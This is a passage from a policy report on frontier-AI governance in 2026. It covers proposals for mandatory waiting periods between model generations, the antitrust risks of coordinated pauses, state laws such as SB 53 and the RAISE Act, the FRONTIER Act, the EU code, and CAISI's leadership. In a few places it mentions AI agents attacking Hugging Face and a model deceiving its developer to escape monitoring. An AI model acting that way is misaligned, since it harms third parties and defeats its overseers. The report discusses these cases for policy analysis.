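5. **Safety thresholds** that a company must meet before it makes its models more capable.

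The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement even if AI did almost all the research. If each model needs its predecessor's help and AI cuts the work on a new model to a few days, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also opposes broad preemption of state safety laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules.

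The proposal has critics on both sides. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to go beyond a slowdown and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan places no limits on the officials who would control AI, and that large companies would write the rules to keep others out. Applying the rules only to the largest developers would spare small firms the cost, but it would not stop those developers from influencing the regulator.

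In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of the plan but doubts that risk assessments and tests would have much force. A company could write a report that satisfies the law without revealing much about the danger. The power to block a model would help, but only if the agency had enough skilled staff to recognise a poor report.

### What companies did without a law

Anthropic took several steps alone. It moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse.

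Anthropic also has a waiting period. When a new model advances the frontier, the company must wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long. The difference roughly shows how far Anthropic will go alone. If rivals are only a few months behind, Anthropic could lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days for each model, but much less by waiting 14.

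A legal waiting period would have to deal with Anthropic's exception carefully. The same work can make a model both safer and more capable, so companies could describe some ordinary research as safety work.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Holland & Knight. Zvi reports that it later published the perplexity of its base models and suggested this as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Rivals could use a shared measure to agree on when progress was too fast, but perplexity does not show whether a model can break into computers or will obey its users.

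Both companies also agreed to host embedded evaluators. An ordinary tester is given the finished model, but an evaluator inside the company could also watch how staff train the model, which warnings they ignore, and whether they follow the published safety plan. This would partly address a weakness of conditional promises by giving rivals better reason to believe that a company had slowed down.

So far the evaluators have less access than the plan promised, according to the commentator Zvi. He calls the commitments excellent but writes that the companies have not provided fully employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement expensive and inconvenient. In November he described OpenAI's version as "somewhat embedded evaluators". He still thinks the companies are doing something useful by letting evaluators in.

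A company has reason to worry about its secrets, since an evaluator might later work for a competitor. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk, but the company still decides which rooms, files and meetings evaluators can access. A law could guarantee evaluators a minimum level of access and stop a company from removing an evaluator for asking awkward questions.

### Why rivals may not simply agree

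The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under the "rule of reason". But they condemn some agreements between competitors "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one, since rivals would be deciding together when to stop developing and releasing products.

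Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this.

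In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work also make it look like a cartel. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk, but one may pause while the others carry on. If the companies sign a contract to pause, they are more likely to keep to it, but the contract is evidence against them. A version in which each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor falls in between.

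Anthropic's clauses on competitors probably avoid this problem, because the company decides alone how to respond to what its rivals do. But it promises to match their safeguards only if it has strong evidence about them, and that evidence would be hard to get without the kind of private exchange that worries antitrust lawyers.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies made a mistake by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that slowed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. A catastrophe would reduce output, but a court would need evidence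 that the pause made one less likely.

Cooperation on safety can also hold safety back. European officials fined carmakers about $1 billion after the companies worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If AI companies agree on a minimum standard, they should leave each other free to exceed it.

### The lawsuits

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which grew out of Musk's xAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The four plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Crowell & Moring wrote in October that plaintiffs had filed more than one such suit.

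Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws* reports that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The article also reports that they cite the employees' July statement as evidence that coordination began months before the essay.

The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praised the same essay on the same day, but their praise did not commit them to reducing output, and Altman's most specific promise concerned evaluators. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed safety for several weeks. Those talks reportedly focused on cooperation rather than a general slowdown, so they help the plaintiffs only if the companies also discussed their pace of development.

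Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating. A company that loses may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of what the company did.

### How government could lower the risk

Officials have several ways to help, but some of them would not cover a slowdown:

| Route | What it would do | Main limit |
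|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Explain how federal officials judge cooperation on safety | Courts and private plaintiffs need not follow them |
| Business review letter | State whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a specific plan | Customers and states can still sue |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Give companies a defence in antitrust cases for carrying out an approved plan | The president must see a possible direct threat to national defence |
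| Exemption for sharing information | Let companies warn each other about threats | Would not cover an agreement to slow down |
| Mandatory waiting period or pause | Replace the agreement between companies with a legal duty | Congress must pass it |

In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the Justice Department and the FTC began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by the summer. Companies can request business review letters now, but Just Security warns that these often take months, which may be too slow when a new model reveals an urgent danger.

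Section 708 suits a temporary slowdown better. It lets the president bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved plan then have a defence under federal and state antitrust law. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

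A pause under section 708 would still be voluntary, so a developer could refuse to join. The president would also have to consider fast AI development a danger to national defence.

A statute would solve more of the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, a company that waited would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

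In September, Amodei asked for something much smaller, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Both may be right, since existing law lets rivals warn each other about a security flaw, but an agreement on the pace of development is much legally riskier.

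### How the administration responded

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's essay. The Accord's signatories meet to discuss standards, but it contains no request that they develop AI more slowly.

His advisers and officials also opposed special treatment for the companies. David Sacks had already mocked Amodei's regulatory ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries do well under safety regulation. Sacks later called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

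*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. The attorney general would have to consult Ferguson before approving an agreement under section 708.

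The Justice Department was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. That policy is a good model for warnings about escaped agents or stolen model weights, but it does not clearly cover agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

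Ferguson's concern is reasonable, because an exemption could help a few companies divide up a very profitable market. But the administration also opposed a law that would make an exemption unnecessary. Developers that wanted to slow down together could therefore do little except slow down separately and hope their rivals followed.

The president's opposition also makes international coordination harder, since American companies cannot negotiate on the government's behalf. China's state-run *Global Times* had already called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

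Congress could act against the president's wishes, but Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. He expects smaller measures to have a better chance, especially as part of bills that Congress has to pass. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have reportedly taken this route by adding a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. The exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data.

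## State and European law that makes company plans binding

Without waiting for Congress, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and lets officials seek fines from those that violate it. The European Union has similar aims but uses a different method.

### How a plan gains legal force

California let developers decide matters such as how reliably a model must refuse dangerous requests. If the legislature had set those rules itself, it would have had to revise them as models improved. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The bill therefore made publishing them compulsory.

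The law applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law leaves the danger thresholds and the safeguards to the developer, so a company could comply by setting a modest standard and meeting it.

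Other duties help people outside the company find out what it is doing:

- When it releases a new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them.
- It reports a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
- It regularly sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.
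- It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Late in the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test falls under that exclusion.

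SB 53 can also give federal guidance legal force. State officials may accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's, even one that is only guidance, if it is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses to use the federal standard violates California law if it fails to meet that standard.

### From a promise to a violation

Suppose the framework OpenAI publishes for California repeats the Preparedness Framework's promise not to release a model rated "High" in biology until the company judges its protections sufficient. OpenAI then tests a new model and rates it "High". The internal safety group plans to review the model's filters in April, but managers release the model in March because they are worried about a rival.

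OpenAI would then have broken its own framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company falsely claimed in its release report that the group had approved the filters, that would be a second violation, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance. An employee who assesses such risks could report both violations to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so customers and rivals could not.

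The result is different if the group approves the filters in March and users bypass them a week later, because OpenAI promised to make a judgement and did so. The attorney general would probably have to show that the review was a sham, which is much harder than showing that no review took place. Like FTC enforcement, the law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to avoid precise promises.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break SB 53.

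Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A developer might worry more about a lawsuit that exposed its internal safety records than about the fine.

### What each state requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, and California added two laws on AI auditors on 9 September.

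| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Start | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same revenue threshold for large developers | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
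| SB 315, Illinois | The same revenue threshold for the audit | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then up to $3 million | Attorney general |
| SB 813, California | Organisations that verify AI systems | Follow state rules for assessing whether a system complies with the law | Signed 9 September 2026 | No fine on developers for going without an assessment | A new state commission, in the version that an Assembly committee analysed |
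| AB 1405, California | AI auditors | Enrol with the state and meet standards of independence and integrity | Signed 9 September 2026 | No fine on developers for going without an audit | Government Operations Agency |

New York legislators sharply cut the penalties they had originally planned, from $10 million and $30 million, to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York kept a requirement that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and the required payment, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This resembles a registration more than a licence, because the developer tells the office about itself and does not have to prove that its model is safe.

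Illinois is the first state to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 53*). The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it, but Illinois can fine companies that don't hire them.

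The Illinois audits have the same weakness as the Accord's. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company complied with its own standards. In the OpenAI example, an auditor should notice that the company released its model before the review but would have no duty to ask whether the filters were good enough.

The two newer California laws cover AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors with standards for independence and transparency, while SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems. In the version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would write the standards for these assessments. Neither law requires developers to hire an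 auditor. MLex (2026) calls them a first step towards future audit requirements. They could be useful before any such requirements exist, since a company that wants a credible audit under the Accord could choose a registered auditor.

### What a president can do about a state law

In EO 14365, issued on 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's complaint about "50 discordant State ones". The order could not cancel these laws, because a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to displace state law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days of the order.

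The order's Justice Department task force exists only to challenge state AI laws. To win, it must persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. No federal statute covers the safety of frontier models, so the task force would probably have to argue that the state law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak.

The main test was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was broader than the frontier laws and covered discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Colorado replaced the act with a milder one on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits probably added to the pressure, but they may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the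 act in 2025.

The order also cuts off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal fund for expanding internet access, specifically the money not meant for building networks. This can influence a state that needs the money, but it can still keep its law if it accepts the loss.

An agency can also claim that existing federal law preempts a state law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission adopts the statement, it will be guidance, and judges can reject its reasoning.

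Political pressure has been the White House's most effective way to stop state AI bills, at least in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia won a state Senate seat that year, after beating a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

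A letter could stop the Utah bill because legislators still had to vote on it. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois survived the year, and Illinois passed its law six months after the order. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

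### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has the power to override state AI laws, which the president lacks, but it has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with a legislative proposal. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposal would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but could still enforce general laws that protect children.

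In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House was wary because it doubted any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on state laws.

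On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size:

- Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual compliance audit.
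- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously.

The last duty would go beyond the state laws by having the verifier judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not only whether the company had kept its word. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. In the OpenAI example, the verifier would have to decide whether the filters were good enough. This is a better question than whether the company complied, but it is hard to answer because nobody has a reliable way to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to decide what goes in them.

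Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored its framework for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated the lapse as one violation.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with a hearing and court review. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have had a clear way to challenge a shutdown, although Commerce might still have used export controls by describing the danger as diversion to foreign militaries.

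In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" could lead to litigation, since a state might argue that its existing law was exempt.

Public Knowledge, a campaign group that had objected to the June draft, backed the narrower bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Unless enacted, the bill will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

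### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

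Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote and can summon executives and officials to testify. But they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If President Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. A strict AI law therefore still depends on either his consent or many Republicans voting against him.

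Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so would help the bill win Democratic votes but make a veto harder to override.

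The elections may have a quicker effect in the states. Democrats took full control of six more states and will hold 30 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The original FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce it if they opted in, so these officials could help enforce federal law too.

### One national standard or many states?

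Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one set of AI rules for all 50 states. At a debate on 1 December, he warned that conflicting requirements could push smaller businesses out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost entirely through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

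The complaint about conflicting rules is fair for AI law as a whole but weaker for frontier models. Only three states have frontier AI laws, their definitions largely match, and their main duties don't apply to small companies. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers deploy the same models everywhere.

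That creates its own problem, because voters in the other 47 states did not elect the people who wrote it. A state also can't run classified tests or negotiate with other countries. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

He argues that states should act because Congress has not. States can also try different rules and let others copy the ones that work. Annual audit requirements spread this way, from a rejected California draft to the Illinois law and then the FRONTIER Act. A freeze would stop such experiments, and Fiefia said in the debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

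Butler suggested that Congress find and match the strongest state protections. A federal floor would allow this and let states go further, but it would not create the single rulebook Schruers wants. Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require faster incident reports but let companies keep their plans secret, and it is unclear whether that would protect people more or less than the federal law.

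Whether Congress should displace state law depends on what it puts in its place. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and emergency powers would do more than the three state laws, so replacing those laws could be reasonable. The ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 included no frontier safety rules to replace them.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets developers' legal duties, but much of the detail is in a document that companies may choose to sign. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

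The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can show compliance by following the Code. Those that don't sign are still bound by the Act and have to show compliance in another way.

The Code also specifies more of a plan's content than SB 53 does. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four dangers: cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must explain to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, but the AI Office reads the explanation and can challenge it.

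Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta later signed the Accord, which has no regulator or penalties, so it may object less to making safety promises than to letting officials enforce them.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while developers that do not sign could expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

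The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission must also give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to answer before fining it, so the first four months were too short to show how firmly it will use these powers.

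## Who is appointed to oversee frontier AI

State and European laws name the officials who enforce them, but Congress has not defined most of the federal jobs overseeing frontier AI. Federal oversight therefore depends more on who holds a few posts. In 2026, two CAISI directors left, and the White House changed its AI adviser, national cyber director and chief of staff.

### How officials get and lose these jobs

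The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm the most senior federal officials. Congress can let the president or the head of a department appoint less senior ones without Senate confirmation. Congress can also give a post a fixed term or limit the reasons for dismissal. If it has done neither, whoever appoints the official can usually dismiss them at any time.

| | CAISI's director | White House adviser | FTC commissioner |
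|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses** | Commerce Department | President | President, with the Senate's consent |
| **Term** | None | None | Seven years |
| **Limits on dismissal** | Few for a newcomer. Career civil servants gain appeal rights after a probationary period. | None | By statute, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| **Party balance** | None | None | At most three of the five from one party |
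| **Ethics rules** | Apply | Apply, but officials can grant waivers | Apply, with a ban on other employment |

An FTC commissioner appears to have the strongest protection from dismissal, though it has weakened. The Supreme Court upheld the statutory limit on dismissing commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one over policy. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without citing any of the reasons the statute allows. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while it considered the case. It heard arguments in December 2025 on whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

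The limit's force depends on the Court's ruling in that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. The September order had already left a commissioner out of office despite wins in two courts. The FTC's chairman has even less job security, because the president chooses which commissioner leads the agency and can change that choice.

Senate confirmation limits appointments in a different way. In November 2026, the White House announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would become acting national cyber director in place of Sean Cairncross. But the president also wanted to nominate her for the permanent job, and a nominee in her position cannot serve in an acting role while the Senate considers her. The White House had to give the acting job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies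 Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The Commerce Department faces no such rule when it replaces CAISI's director.

Ethics rules apply to all three posts. A criminal law bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances, so someone with shares in an AI company has to sell them, stay out of decisions about the company, or get a waiver. A separate rule applies for a year to new officials, who should normally stay out of cases involving a former employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless an ethics officer gives permission.

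Neither rule stops the government from hiring people who have worked for AI developers. For example, a researcher who moved from Google to CAISI could help design general tests immediately, but would normally need permission to assess a Google model during the first year.

### CAISI's directors since 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. She later took a job at Anthropic.

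In April 2026 Collin Burns became director and lost the job within days. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in court against the Pentagon over its exclusion from military contracts.

Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior research posts in the Navy, then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Fall resigned after three months and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head in July.

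Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director of CAISI within weeks. But on 8 November the Associated Press reported that Raman, the head of NIST, was still doing both jobs. No appointment is known since then, so he was apparently still in charge of CAISI in early December. He also has to run the rest of NIST, which is far larger.

Official statements confirm only part of this history:

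| Event | What officials have confirmed | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's exit | No public reason | His past work at Anthropic was the reason |
| Fall's exit | A Commerce spokesperson confirmed that he resigned | Everyone had understood from the start that he was an interim director |
| Raman's appointment | A named spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, announced it | He had already spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job |
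| White House supervision | No public confirmation | Staff report informally to a White House office |

The last row may matter more than who the director is. A senior Commerce official told The Information, a technology news site, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage CAISI jointly with the department. CNA dates the invitation to six months before October, which would be about when Burns lost his job. If this account is correct, Fall never had full control of the centre he was supposed to direct. Clayton may have taken over Cairncross's role in managing CAISI in November, but no official has said so publicly.

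### David Sacks, in and out of office

President-elect Trump announced in December 2024 that David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, would be his "AI and crypto czar". Czar is a nickname for an adviser who coordinates policy on one subject, and the job has no powers of its own. Sacks worked as a special government employee, a category for people the government expects to need for no more than 130 days a year. This allowed him to keep his job at his firm, Craft Ventures.

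Sacks's investments created a conflict of interest, since AI policy could change their value. White House lawyers gave him two ethics waivers in 2025, one in March for cryptocurrency and one in June for AI. The law permits a waiver when an official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies linked to AI. He denied having a conflict.

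The administration gave Sacks a waiver for investments he still had, but reportedly removed Burns over a job he had already left. One difference is that CAISI's director handles tests of particular companies' models, including Anthropic's, while Sacks mostly advised on policy for the whole industry. But officials could have asked Burns to stay out of decisions about Anthropic for a year, as the ethics rules provide. If the *Post*'s account is right, his removal looks more like a reaction to the quarrel with Anthropic than an ordinary application of those rules.

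Sacks left his White House job in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy adviser, also stepped down in 2026. The Associated Press notes that both men had expertise in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of AI models.

Leaving office did little to reduce Sacks's influence. In May he reportedly helped persuade the president to postpone the order on pre-release review. In September he wrote that AI leaders who wanted to slow down should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The next month the administration's new AI task force chose him to lead its study of AI risks. An adviser whose influence comes from the president's trust can keep it after leaving office, when most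 of the office's duties to the public no longer apply.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October 2026. Four officials lead it, all of whom kept their other jobs:

| Leader | Main office | Role in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair, and joint leader of a working group on the Accord |
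| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
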